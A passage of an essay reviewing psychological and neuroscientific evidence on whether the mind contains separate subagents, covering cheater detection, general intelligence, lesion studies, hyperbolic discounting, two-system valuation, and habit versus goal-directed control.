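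Gigerenzer and Hug (1992) found evidence that people who do well on these problems aren't just applying logic better. One rule was that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. People who took the employee's side mostly checked employees who had worked at the weekend and those who had had no day off, which is the logical answer. People who took the employer's side tended to check employees who had *not* worked at the weekend and those who *had* taken a day off. This is logically wrong, but it would catch employees who took a day off without having worked at the weekend.

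*Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* reports that doing a second task at the same time lowered people's scores on an ordinary version of the puzzle but not on a version about cheating. This fits Fodor's idea that modules run automatically.

However, people also do well with safety rules, such as "If you work with toxic chemicals, then you have to wear a safety mask". Someone who breaks this rule isn't cheating anybody, so Cosmides and Tooby suggest that we have another specialised mechanism for hazards. Many of their critics think that a single mechanism deals with every rule about what people may or must do. If the critics are right, a brain injury that makes someone worse at reasoning about one kind of rule should make them worse at the other.

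### A patient who missed the cheats

Stone and colleagues tested this with R.M., a man who damaged his brain in a bicycle accident in 1974, when he was 25. He lost tissue in the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, and at the front of both temporal lobes. The injury also cut off both amygdalae, which are important for emotion, from their main source of input. His IQ was close to average, and he volunteered five days a week at a hospital, where his co-workers liked him. But he sometimes found social life puzzling, and his family said he didn't realise when someone was taking advantage of him.

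He worked through 18 card problems about social contracts and 23 about precautions. The two sets had the same logic and nearly the same average length, and 37 people without brain damage had found them equally difficult. Stone and colleagues also tested two patients, R.B. and B.G., whose large injuries partly overlapped with his.

| | Precautions correct | Social contracts correct | Difference in points |
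|---|---|---|---|
| R.M. | 70.0% | 38.9% | 31.1 |
| R.B. | 85.0% | 83.0% | 2.0 |
| B.G. | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| People without brain damage (average) | 71.0% | 69.8% | 1.2 |

R.M. did about as well on precautions as the average person without brain damage, but much worse on social contracts. The gap between his scores was about 2.6 standard deviations larger than the average gap in the comparison group. The size of his injury doesn't explain this gap, because R.B. had lost more tissue. The problems R.M. got wrong weren't generally the ones other people found hard, though one set could still have been harder in some way that affected only him. Stone and colleagues say that a patient with the opposite pattern, good at contracts and bad at precautions, would considerably strengthen the case.

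A score of 38.9 per cent means the man solved seven of 18 problems, while the average person solved twelve or thirteen, so the result depends on one man and a difference of five or six problems. It is also unclear which ability he had lost. He was worse than R.B. and B.G. at noticing when someone in a story had said something awkward, and at picking out words to do with the mind, such as "know" and "imagine". He may have had trouble understanding other people's thoughts and intentions in general, which matter more in problems about contracts than in problems about safety masks. Understanding them would still be a specialised ability, but a broader one than catching cheats.

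### Relevance

In *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) use relevance, rather than a cheat detector, to explain why people do better with social rules. They argue that people hardly reason about the cards. People interpret the rule as they would any other remark, by drawing consequences from it until one seems relevant enough, and then choose the cards that consequence is about. A consequence is more relevant the more it tells them and the less effort it takes to draw.

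"If there is an A, then there is a 4" easily suggests that some cards have an A and a 4, so people turn over the A and the 4. "If you borrow my car, then you have to fill up the tank" suggests that nobody should bring the car back empty, so people check the borrower and the empty tank. If this explanation is right, it should be possible to write an easy problem that doesn't involve cheating or danger.

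Sperber and his co-authors wrote a version of Wason's selection task about a machine that prints cards. The machine should print an E on the back of every card with a 6 on the front, but it has sometimes been printing an A instead. The manager repairs it and says that if a card has a 6 on the front, it has an E on the back. This rule is as abstract as Wason's, but the story makes it clear that the error to look for is a 6 with an A. More than half the participants correctly chose to turn over the 6 and the A.

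The gain doesn't require cheating, but there could still be a mechanism for detecting it, and R.M.'s scores are hard to explain by interpretation alone. Stone and colleagues count the relevance account among the theories in which one set of procedures handles both kinds of rule, so damage to those procedures should lower both of his scores. A defender of relevance could reply that R.M. interprets rules normally but no longer readily thinks of the person who takes the benefit without meeting the requirement. He would then draw some other consequence from a social contract and choose the wrong cards. On this reading, R.M. has lost a specialised ability that supplies ideas to a general process of interpretation.

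The science writer Carl Zimmer reports Sperber's view that the card puzzle can't support such strong claims about human reasoning. Sperber has himself defended the idea that much of human thought is modular, but he objects to this piece of evidence.

Content can also affect reasoning without any evolved mechanism for the topic. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* found that language models also answer more accurately when a problem's content supports the correct inference. The models may only be reproducing this effect from the human writing they were trained on, but the result shows that the effect can be learned.

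### Why test scores go together

Scores on almost all mental tests are positively correlated. People with a good vocabulary, for example, tend to be better than average at arithmetic, memory and puzzles with shapes. We might not expect this if the mind consisted of unrelated mechanisms. Charles Spearman noticed the pattern in 1904 and explained it with a general factor, which he called *g*.

A factor is a quantity that statisticians calculate from test scores to account for the correlations between them. Suppose that every pair of tests in a set has a correlation of 0.5. A single factor correlated at about 0.71 with each test would produce this pattern, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. It would also account for half of the variation in each test. Correlations between real tests vary, but according to *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026), the general factor, *g*, can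 account for nearly half of the differences between people across a wide range of tests.

The general factor is a summary of people's test scores. It does not establish that people have a single general capacity, which some have more of than others, because at least two models produce the same correlations without one.

The *mutualism model* of van der Maas and colleagues (2006) starts with abilities that have nothing in common but help each other to grow. For example, a child who reads well can learn more arithmetic from books, and a child who is good at arithmetic can follow more of what she reads. Each ability grows until it reaches a limit, which depends partly on its own resources and partly on the other abilities. With just reading (*r*) and arithmetic (*a*), the final levels are

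*r* = *Kᵣ* + *ma* and *a* = *Kₐ* + *mr*,

where *Kᵣ* and *Kₐ* are the levels each would reach alone and *m* is the strength of the help. If both *K*s are 10 and *m* is 0.25, both abilities end at 13.3. If another child has a *Kᵣ* of 16 and the same *Kₐ*, she ends with 19.7 for reading and 14.9 for arithmetic, so she is better at arithmetic only because she started with an advantage in reading. Even if *Kᵣ* and *Kₐ* are completely unrelated across a population (and vary equally), the final abilities will have a correlation of 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), or 0.47.

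If abilities help each other, as in this model, people who are ahead in one should later improve faster in others. Kievit and colleagues (2017) found that adolescents and young adults who scored higher on vocabulary later gained more in reasoning, and vice versa.

*Process overlap theory*, from Kovacs and Conway (2016), explains the correlations by the mental processes that different tests share. Every problem needs several processes, and different tests have some of them in common. The basic idea is about a century old. Suppose one test uses processes A and B, another uses B and C, and a third uses C and A. If the processes are unrelated, vary equally and add up, each pair of tests will have a correlation of 0.5. A single factor explained this same pattern above, but here no process is common to all three tests.

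Kovacs and Conway add that some processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions, are needed in far more tests than others and act as bottlenecks. For example, if someone has a 50 per cent chance of keeping track of a problem and a 90 per cent chance of knowing the words in it, her chance of solving it is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent. Learning every word in the dictionary would only raise this to 50 per cent. The same bottleneck limits her on a puzzle about shapes, so scores on the two kinds of problem correlate. Some of the processes in this theory are quite general, but there are several of them, and *g* is only an index of how well they work overall.

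All three accounts can fit the same table of correlations, so we can't use it to decide which is right. The table also isn't evidence about goals, because a dozen subagents could share Spearman's *g*, and the many abilities in the mutualism model could all serve one purpose.

### The multiple-demand network

If people have a single general capacity, some parts of the brain may work on every kind of hard problem. Brain scans show something like this. A set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes, which the neuroscientist John Duncan calls the *multiple-demand network*, becomes active in many different demanding tasks. According to *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* (2026), the network includes the intraparietal sulcus towards the back of the brain, the inferior frontal sulcus at the side, and the anterior insula and anterior cingulate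 deeper in. *Binet's Error* describes Duncan's theory that the frontal lobes set up a hierarchy of goals for a task, maintain those goals and check progress towards them.

Brain scans show which regions are active during a task, but not which ones are necessary for it. To find that out, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, studied 80 people with lasting damage to one area of the brain. They measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned facts, with two timed tests in which people had to complete patterns of shapes or find the odd one out among sets of letters. They used each patient's age and reading test result to estimate how well the patient would have done before the injury, and took the difference between that estimate and the actual score as the loss.

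The researchers mapped the multiple-demand network by scanning 63 healthy people during a memory task, and the language system by scanning 220 people as they read sentences and made-up words. The regions are close together and vary from person to person, so the researchers weighted each point in the brain by how many of the healthy people had used it. For each patient, they added up the weights of the damaged points.

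Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence (correlation −0.304), while damage to the language system had almost no correlation with fluid intelligence (0.043). The pattern reversed for verbal fluency, measured by how many words beginning with a given letter patients could name in a minute. After the researchers controlled for intelligence, language damage predicted lower fluency (−0.275) and multiple-demand damage did not. This double dissociation is the kind of evidence that was missing for R.M.

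The effect is fairly small, however, since a correlation of −0.304 accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in loss between patients. The study also excluded people with obvious aphasia (difficulty using or understanding language), so it provides little evidence about how severe damage to the language system affects reasoning.

The results of other lesion studies partly agree. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010) studied 241 patients and linked *g* to a limited set of frontal and parietal regions and the nerve fibres between them. A Cambridge thesis, *The Role of the Multiple-Demand System in Fluid Intelligence and Selective Attention* (2024), found that damage to a closely related network predicted loss of fluid intelligence in 174 patients, even after allowing for damage to other networks. But it could not separate this effect from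 the effect of total damage.

*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) reports the main contrary result. The researchers gave 227 patients with brain damage and 165 healthy people 12 puzzles from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a standard test in which people complete patterns. The healthy group solved 8.7 on average, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes 8.1, those with left frontal damage 7.7 and those with right frontal damage 6.5. Scores did not differ significantly with the presence or extent of damage to the multiple-demand network.

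Unlike Woolgar and colleagues, Cipolotti and colleagues measured extent as the *share* of each patient's injury that fell inside the network. An injury of 2 cubic centimetres entirely inside the network counts as 100 per cent, while one of 40 cubic centimetres that is half inside counts as 50 per cent, although it destroys ten times as much of the network. Only 23 of the patients with scans had no damage to the network, which made the comparison between patients with and without such damage rather weak. And when Cipolotti and colleagues analysed the parts of the network separately, damage to one part on the right side did predict lower scores. Their results count against the idea that the whole network matters equally, but some of it may still matter a lot.

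The same group extended this work in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025), with 247 patients, some of whom had also been in the earlier study. Patients with right frontal damage did worst at finding analogies between sets of numbers. They got 63 per cent correct, compared with 73 per cent for patients with left frontal damage and 79 per cent for healthy people. They were also worse than left frontal patients at noticing when a question had no definite answer. For example, if Chris gets better grades than both Helen and Dorothy, we can't tell which of the two women does better. Similar right frontal regions mattered for analogies, deduction and Raven's puzzles, but verbal fluency and a test of resisting distraction depended on the left frontal lobe. Patients with damage further back were not significantly impaired on either reasoning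 test.

Mole and colleagues take this as support for the view that the frontal lobes carry out several separable processes, one of which may keep several new ideas active at once. Their view is closer to process overlap theory than to the idea of a single general capacity.

Sozer and colleagues asked what happens to the specialised abilities once *g* is accounted for. Using scores on up to 23 tests from 473 patients, they mapped the brain damage associated with poor memory, language, spatial ability and mental speed. The maps overlapped significantly less when they used a statistical model that separates *g* from these abilities. Two patients who scored badly on spatial ability show why. One had damage in the right hemisphere and normal *g*, while the other had damage in the left hemisphere and low *g*, with no specific spatial problem.

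This suggests that people have both specialised abilities and something that affects performance much more widely. But Sozer and colleagues mapped *g* mainly to the left hemisphere, whereas the studies with Raven's puzzles point to the right. Their measure of *g* came from a mixture of verbal and visual tasks, while Raven's puzzles are purely visual. They acknowledge that language demands might explain the leftward pattern, though they have some evidence against it. Until researchers agree on where the general capacity is, it is hard to be confident that they are all measuring the same thing.

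Solving puzzles also differs from planning a day. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier findings that loss of fluid intelligence predicts poor scores on several standard tests of mental control, but not on a more lifelike task. Someone might therefore still be able to complete patterns but be unable to organise a trip to Edinburgh.

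### Abilities and aims

If Cosmides and Tooby are right that R.M. has lost a cheat detector, it is still unclear whether the detector was a subagent. It seems to meet the condition about removal, since R.M. still reasons well about safety and still goes to work. It fits the condition about targets less well, because "find people who take the benefit without meeting the requirement" is little more than a description of what the detector does. The card puzzle doesn't test whether the detector finds another way when its usual route is blocked, because people can only choose cards.

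A subagent that was trying to prevent cheating would do more than recognise it. If a friend hid the fuel gauge, the subagent might lead the car's owner to weigh the car or question the passengers. We could also find out whether R.M. has lost the aim of preventing cheating or only the ability to detect it, by telling him plainly that someone has cheated him. If he demanded his money back, he would still have the aim, and the detector would have supplied information for it, much as the traveller's skill with timetables serves her wish to reach Edinburgh.

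The multiple-demand network is not a good candidate for a subagent either, but for a different reason. In the Cambridge thesis, 30 healthy people looked for a particular colour or shape on one side of a screen. The activity patterns in the network reflected only the information that mattered for the current task. The network therefore seems to be retargetable and may be part of the underlying optimiser, but these results don't suggest that it has a target of its own.

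Patients with frontal damage sometimes show what Duncan calls *goal neglect*. They understand and remember an instruction, such as to switch sides when a signal appears, but don't act on it. Knowing a goal is apparently not enough to pursue it, and the network may supply some of what else is needed. But the experimenter chose the goal in these tests, so they don't show whether a person's everyday goals belong to one optimiser or several. Separate optimisers for sleep, dinner and savings might take turns using one network, or a hundred modules might all serve a single set of preferences.

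## Human motives: one valuation or several

People often break plans they made for themselves. On Monday the traveller may decide to save her money for a concert on Sunday, then spend it on dinner on Friday and feel annoyed with herself before she leaves the table. She knew how to save the money, so lack of ability doesn't explain what she did. It looks more as if one part of her wanted the concert and another wanted dinner. Such episodes are the main everyday reason for thinking that people contain several agents.

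### A planner and many doers

The economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin (1981) built a model from this idea in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, which divides a person into a far-sighted planner and short-sighted doers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) writes in a summary of Thaler's work that self-control problems can stop people carrying out their best plan even if they can work out what it is.

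In an earlier draft, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) give each period its own doer, who controls spending in that period and cares only about enjoying it. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against all the person's future income and spend it all. The planner cares about every doer's enjoyment but never spends anything herself. She can impose rules, such as a ban on borrowing, or she can change what the doers enjoy, for instance by making them feel guilty, which reduces spending only by making it less pleasant.

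Suppose the traveller has £100 for two weeks, and a doer who spends *c* pounds gets 2√*c* units of enjoyment. The first doer would spend everything and get 20 units, leaving nothing for the second. A rule that gives each of them £50 produces 14.1 units each, or 28.3 in total. If the planner uses guilt instead, she has to take away about 0.14 units for every pound spent to make the first doer stop at £50. The first doer then gets only 7.1 units and the total is 21.2, barely more than the 20 units without any control.

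This would explain why people pay to limit their own choices. For many years, Americans put money into Christmas clubs, savings schemes that paid no interest, instead of ordinary savings accounts. Some college basketball players who had already signed professional contracts asked for a $10,000 bonus payable on graduation, to give themselves a reason to finish their degrees. Companies similarly limit their employees' choices. A bank owner who judges loan applicants well in interviews may still make her employees use a fixed scoring formula, because they don't keep the profits and may be careless.

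Shefrin and Thaler treat these similarities as a test of their model, but they say only that people behave *as if* they had two sets of preferences. Although the similarities show that a person and a bank face the same kind of problem, they don't show that a person contains separate agents, as a bank does.

The economist Robert Strotz had proposed a model without a planner in 1955. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest living brother controls the income from an estate for a year and then dies, leaving the next in charge. Shefrin and Thaler object that this explains why the person's preferences change but not why he should side with the earlier ones. If at three o'clock a man wants fish for dinner but knows he will want meat by dinner time, he has a reason to buy fish only if he thinks his afternoon preference is the better one. They therefore distinguish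 changing preferences from a conflict between two sets of preferences at the same moment, and only the conflict requires a model with a planner and a doer.

### One valuation that reverses itself

A single way of valuing things is enough to make preferences change over time. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward worth *A* when it arrives is worth

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

when it is still *D* days away, where *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1, dinner on Friday evening will be worth 10 to the traveller when she eats it, and the concert on Sunday evening will be worth 24 when she hears it.

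| | Dinner on Friday | Concert on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| On Monday evening | 10 / 5 = 2.0 | 24 / 7 = 3.4 |
| On Friday evening | 10 / 1 = 10.0 | 24 / 3 = 8.0 |

On Monday she prefers the concert, but on Friday morning, about ten hours before dinner, she switches to preferring dinner, although she has learned nothing new and the formula is the same throughout.

This can't happen under *exponential discounting*, in which each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same number. If that number is 0.7, the concert is worth about 1.2 times as much as dinner (24 × 0.49 / 10), however far away they both are. If it is 0.6, dinner is always worth more.

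A reversal of preference doesn't show that a person has two agents in her, and neither does committing herself in advance. If on Monday she values a concert more than what she predicts she will want on Friday, she has a reason to pay someone to lock her money away until Sunday.

The feeling of conflict on Friday is harder to explain this way, because if she scores dinner at 10 and the concert at 8, she seems to have nothing to regret. But she knows that she preferred the concert for most of the week and will probably wish on Sunday that she had a ticket. That knowledge might be enough to spoil her dinner, even if she has only one set of preferences.

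### Bargaining with later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie uses the same hyperbolic discount curves to explain how people resist temptation. In his account, a person is a population of interests that dominate at different times and bargain with one another. Ainslie (2012) argues in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* that these curves are enough to produce self-control, without a separate planner to impose it.

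One of his devices is what he calls a private side bet, which Shefrin and Thaler illustrate with doughnuts. One doughnut makes almost no difference to anyone's weight, so a dieter who considers each doughnut separately will eat them all. If she bets with herself that she will never eat one, eating a single doughnut puts the whole diet at risk.

The traveller can do the same with concerts. Suppose she faces the same choice every week and believes that whatever she does this Friday, she will do on the next three Fridays too. On Friday evening, four dinners are worth

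10 + 1.25 + 0.67 + 0.45 = 12.4,

and four concerts are worth

8 + 2.4 + 1.41 + 1 = 12.8.

She therefore skips dinner, though she would choose it if she considered this Friday alone. If she bundled only three weeks, she would still choose dinner, by 11.9 to 11.8. Bundling would make no difference under exponential discounting, because the ratio between the values of the two rewards would be the same in every pair.

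This bargain is like the contracts between members of Wentworth and Lorell's committee, except that nobody can enforce it. Her Friday self would do best to have dinner this week and let the later selves start saving. She refrains only because she thinks that if she gives in now, she will have no reason to expect the later selves to resist.

Ainslie's model involves real conflict between Monday's self and Friday's self, but these are the same brain at different times. They aren't components, because nobody could remove one and leave the other working.

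Luo, Ainslie and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral and Neural Evidence of Incentive Bias for Immediate Rewards*, tested a related prediction. If people add some self-control when they choose, their choices should be more patient than their reactions to each reward would suggest. The researchers found pairs of rewards that each person liked equally, one available that day and a larger one available in four months. Participants could then win each reward separately by pressing a button quickly. They responded faster for the immediate reward, and several brain regions that react to incentives also responded more strongly to it.

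These results are a problem for the simplest single valuation, which gives each reward one score for all purposes. They fit Ainslie's theory, but they could also come from a single agent that considers more consequences when comparing two rewards than when trying to win one.

### Parts that protect

In a series of LessWrong essays beginning in 2019, Kaj Sotala describes the mind as closer to a society of subagents. He combines Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy, with the neuroscientific idea that many specialised processes compete to put information into a shared *global workspace*, which makes the winner's information available to all the rest. The therapy describes parts of the mind that carry painful memories, parts that try to prevent anything from triggering those memories, and parts that rush to suppress the pain if something does.

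Suppose the traveller once missed a connection and spent a frightening night at a station. One part of her might now watch for tight connections and alert her to them, so that she books trains with an hour between them. If a train is late anyway, another part might get her to scroll through her phone until the panic subsides. The parts don't have to know about each other, and she may not know why she dislikes short connections.

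Sotala's account is more specific than the friend's committee of Sleep, Dinner and Savings because it gives the parts particular jobs and histories. But an alarm about tight connections could be a learned prediction with no aim of its own. Her reaction to her phone running out of battery would be more revealing. If she immediately started a crossword or an argument, something in her would be adjusting to keep the panic away. Even then, that something might be her ordinary planner looking for relief.

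### Two systems in the scanner

If separate parts care about the present and the future, they might use different regions of the brain. In 2004, a team led by the neuroscientist Samuel McClure looked for such regions. They started from a formula that gives an immediate reward its full value, but multiplies every later reward by a number *β*, and by another number *δ* for each period of delay. With *β* at 0.4 and *δ* at 1, the traveller compares 10 with 9.6 on Friday, and 4 with 9.6 on Monday, so her preference reverses as it did under hyperbolic discounting. The team hypothesised that *β* and *δ* reflected two systems, one valuing mainly immediate rewards and the other more patient.

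Fourteen people were scanned while they chose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one at least two weeks after it. The sums ranged from $5 to $40 and the dates from the same day to six weeks later. At the end, each person received one of their chosen rewards, picked at random.

Several brain regions were more active when one of the options was available that day. They included the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, which respond to rewards. Regions in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were equally active whatever the delays. When people could have had money that day but chose to wait, these lateral prefrontal and parietal regions were more active than the first group. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the work to thirsty people who chose between small drinks of juice or water, with delays of minutes.

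The results have a simpler explanation, however. An immediate reward is usually worth more to people than a delayed one, so a region that tracked the value of *every* reward would also be more active when money was available that day. McClure's team tried to allow for this, but they assumed everybody discounted the future at a constant 7.5 per cent a week. A constant rate gives no special weight to today, so their correction may have missed much of the extra value of immediate rewards.

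### One signal for now and later

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested the simpler explanation in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice* (2007). Ten people repeatedly chose between receiving a fixed sum of money immediately and a larger sum later. Kable and Glimcher used each person's choices to work out how quickly that person discounted the future, and so how much each delayed sum was worth to them.

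Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the value of the *delayed* reward. McClure's team had assigned these regions, among others, to the impatient system. A system that valued only immediate rewards should have responded little to a payment several months away, even if the person was patient enough to wait for it.

McClure's team compared choices with and without an immediate option, but every choice in the 2007 study included one. In *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, Kable and Glimcher (2010) also included choices between two delayed rewards, and found that the same regions tracked the value of both immediate and delayed rewards.

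The choices were also surprising, because people discounted each reward from the date of the *soonest available* one, not from the present. If the traveller did this on Monday, she would count the delays from Friday and score dinner at 10 and the concert at 8. She would choose dinner straight away, so she would have no good intention to abandon on Friday. Glimcher, Kable and Louie similarly report in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity* that neither the standard theory nor models of inner conflict fitted the choices of ten people, who each made between 576 and 720.

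People do order too much in restaurants, so the curve may not fully explain broken plans. Shefrin and Thaler describe a man who orders more than he can eat whenever he is hungry and can smell the kitchen, but who would order the right amount if he phoned in his order at three o'clock. Hunger and the smell of food could simply raise the score that one valuation gives to dinner.

### What eighty studies found

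*A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting* (Lakhani, Souther and colleagues, 2026) combined 80 brain-imaging studies of choices between sooner and later sums of money, with 3,235 participants. The two-system view predicts more activity in the reward regions when people take the sooner sum, and more in the control regions when they wait. Neither pattern appeared reliably. Choosing to wait was most clearly associated with activity in the part of the left motor cortex that helps move the right hand. In most of the studies behind this result, participants were told to choose the later reward with their right middle finger and the sooner one with their right index finger.

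Results for subjective value were much more consistent. Of the 24 studies that reported where brain activity tracked it, 15 found a peak within a centimetre of the same point in the striatum. Lakhani and colleagues came across only two studies that looked for activity tracking subjective value and found none, compared with 20 that found no extra activity when people took the sooner sum.

Kable is one of the paper's four authors, so the result isn't wholly independent of the original dispute. The paper also gives McClure's team some support, because choices that included an immediate reward produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. However, only nine studies contributed to this finding, and the same region tracks value in general.

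Another meta-analysis, *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, partly conflicts with the first. It found that impulsive choices were consistently associated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum, but these regions largely overlapped with the ones that track subjective value. It found no region consistently associated with patient choices, so, like the first, it doesn't support a separate system for patience.

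The evidence therefore favours one value signal over a contest between a patient region and an impatient one. Kable and Glimcher describe the valuation regions as a final common pathway, so several motives could still feed into that signal before it guides a choice. Brain scanners are too coarse to show whether they do, because each point in an image averages over a very large number of neurons, some of which might respond to food and others to money.

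### Separate needs

Separate motives may be divided by need, as in the traveller's committee, rather than by time. Hunger and thrift could each have its own valuation, covering both now and later.

*Differences in Discounting Behavior and Brain Responses for Food and Money Reward* compared how 28 people discounted food and money. The same exponential model described both, although the researchers had expected people to use different strategies, and discounting was steeper for food. Money was associated with more activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the right dorsal striatum and the left hippocampus, and food with more activity in the left temporoparietal junction. These differences are weak evidence for separate motives, because choices about money may just require more arithmetic. Lakhani and colleagues note that the few studies of juice, cigarettes and arousing pictures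 found activity in broadly the same regions as studies of money, though some also found activity specific to one kind of reward.

To choose between a meal and £10, a person has to combine different considerations at some point. *Encoding of Marginal Utility across Time in the Human Brain* suggests that the dorsal striatum helps to combine a reward's size and delay into a single measure of value.

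Experiments on animals give a clearer reason to think that needs have separate sources. When neuroscientists switch on AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, a well-fed mouse starts eating within minutes and will work to get food. These cells are a separate part that changes what the mouse pursues, but they don't seem to find the food for it. This is the same arrangement that seemed possible when the traveller found the buffet car shut, with hunger setting the goal and a general planner finding the pasty.

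So people may well have several sources of motivation and one place where they are compared. Such a source would be a subagent only if it could also find its own ways to get what it was for. (Engineers have built artificial learners with a separate module for each need, where the parts are known in advance.)

### Habits and goals in rats

Studies of how animals control their actions provide better evidence for separate parts. The main method is *outcome devaluation*. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making the rat ill after it eats the food. The rat then gets access to the lever again, but pressing it now produces no food.

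The last step matters because the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. If it presses less, it must be combining what it knows about the lever with how much it now wants the food. Psychologists call this goal-directed control. If it presses as much as before, they call the pressing a habit. Christopher Adams showed in 1982 that rats with moderate training pressed less after he devalued the food, but rats with much longer training kept pressing.

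Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau reported in 2003 that different parts of the rat's prefrontal cortex support these two kinds of control. They damaged one of two neighbouring areas, the prelimbic or the infralimbic cortex, and trained each rat a little on one response and a lot on another. They then let the rats fill up on the food that each response had earned.

| | After a little training | After a lot of training |
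|---|---|---|
| Undamaged rats | Respond less | Keep responding |
| Prelimbic damage | Keep responding | Keep responding |
| Infralimbic damage | Respond less | Respond less |

Rats with prelimbic damage behaved as if even their new responses were habits, while rats with infralimbic damage never seemed to form habits. This is a double dissociation, so general clumsiness or a poor memory for levers can't explain it. In another study published the same year, Coutureau and Killcross temporarily switched off the infralimbic cortex of rats after long training, and the rats became sensitive to the food's value again, so long training doesn't erase a rat's knowledge of what a response is for.

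It is less clear how far this applies to people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five experiments in which they tried to create habits in people through longer training, and none made people less sensitive to devaluation.

### The two-step task

Researchers usually study the distinction in people with a different method, a game that Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. The game distinguishes two ways of learning, which *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* (Shahar, Hauser and colleagues, 2019) describes as two systems in the brain. A *model-free* system records how well each action has turned out, while a *model-based* system predicts where each action will lead.

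Suppose the traveller has to choose between two coaches. The red coach goes to York with probability 0.7 and to Leeds with probability 0.3, and the blue coach has the reverse probabilities. (*Active inference and the two-step task* gives the same probabilities for the original game.) In either city, she picks one of two restaurants and may or may not get a table. The chance of a table at each restaurant drifts over time, so she has to keep learning.

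One day she takes the red coach, ends up in Leeds and gets a table. A model-free learner is then more likely to take the red coach again, because the last trip on it went well. A model-based learner is more likely to switch to the blue coach, because it usually goes to Leeds. If she thinks her chance of a table is 0.8 in Leeds and 0.4 in York, the red coach gives her a chance of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52, while the blue coach gives her 0.68.

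Daw and colleagues tested 17 people and found signs of both model-free and model-based learning. A reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as a model-free learner would, but the effect was stronger after a common journey than after a rare one, as model-based learning predicts. Signals in the striatum, a brain region that many researchers had associated with model-free learning, reflected both kinds of calculation. This counts against a neat division like the one in rats.

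The mixture in people's choices may not be evidence of two systems either. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) showed that fairly small changes to the game can make a purely model-free learner produce the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of model-based learning. In 2020, Feher da Silva and Hare argued that a purely model-based learner who has misunderstood the game can also look like a mixture, for instance if she believes that something irrelevant affects where the coaches go. When they gave people clearer instructions, with a story that explained why the first choice led where it did, people's choices became almost entirely model-based.

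The original game also hardly rewarded players for using the more demanding strategy, as *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes. A single planner that saved effort when extra effort brought little benefit might therefore look like two competing systems.

There is also some evidence that people do use model-free learning. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers another way for a planner to imitate a habit, which is to choose two actions at once as a fixed sequence. It describes experiments designed to distinguish these planned sequences from model-free learning, and concludes that people use both. So people probably have some model-free learning, but the standard game is a poor way to measure how much.

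### What a habit wants

The double dissociation in rats is the strongest evidence here that one mind contains separate controllers. But one of them, habit, can't be goal-directed even though it can drive behaviour, because psychologists define a habit by its insensitivity to the value of its outcome.

The process that *forms* habits is a better candidate. A model-free learner gradually drops actions that are no longer rewarded and repeats those that bring more reward, so over many trials it steers towards reward. It might count as a simple optimiser with its own target. But it adjusts only after the animal has tried an action and seen the result, so when the usual route is blocked, it can't work out another one in advance.

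The goal-directed controller can work one out, but its target depends on what the rat currently values. After a large meal, the same machinery stops pursuing food and can pursue something else. Like the multiple-demand network, it seems to be machinery for reaching goals that come from elsewhere, so it isn't a second agent with different wishes.

A habit can still get in the way of a plan. If a traveller sets out for the station on a Saturday and finds herself on the road to her office, that doesn't show that part of her wanted to go to work. If the road were closed, a subagent that wanted to reach the office would look for a diversion, whereas a habit would leave her stopped at the barrier.

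## Markets, colonies and learners with known parts

In people and rats, researchers have to infer the parts from injuries, brain scans and choices. In a market or an ant colony we can see the parts, and in a computer program programmers write them. We can therefore use these systems to ask what the parts of an optimiser must be like, including whether they need goals of their own.

### Is all intelligence collective?

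Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues (2023), in *All intelligence is collective intelligence*, argue that every intelligent system is a group of interacting parts. They find similar group processes in animal groups, bodies, brains, small groups of people, cultures and evolution, and ask what is left to call individual intelligence. When a woman solves a puzzle, for example, a psychologist may credit her, while a neuroscientist may credit several regions of her brain, each with millions or billions of neurons. Falandays and colleagues see a brain as a collective whose members have become exceptionally dependent on one another.

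The biologist Michael Levin says much the same, and told Big Think that this is because "we are all made of parts". In *Collective intelligence*, McMillen and Levin (2024) describe living things as nested levels, each of which solves its own kind of problem, such as keeping its chemistry stable or growing into the right shape. In *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, Watson and Levin (2023) add that organisms work properly only because their parts keep some autonomy.

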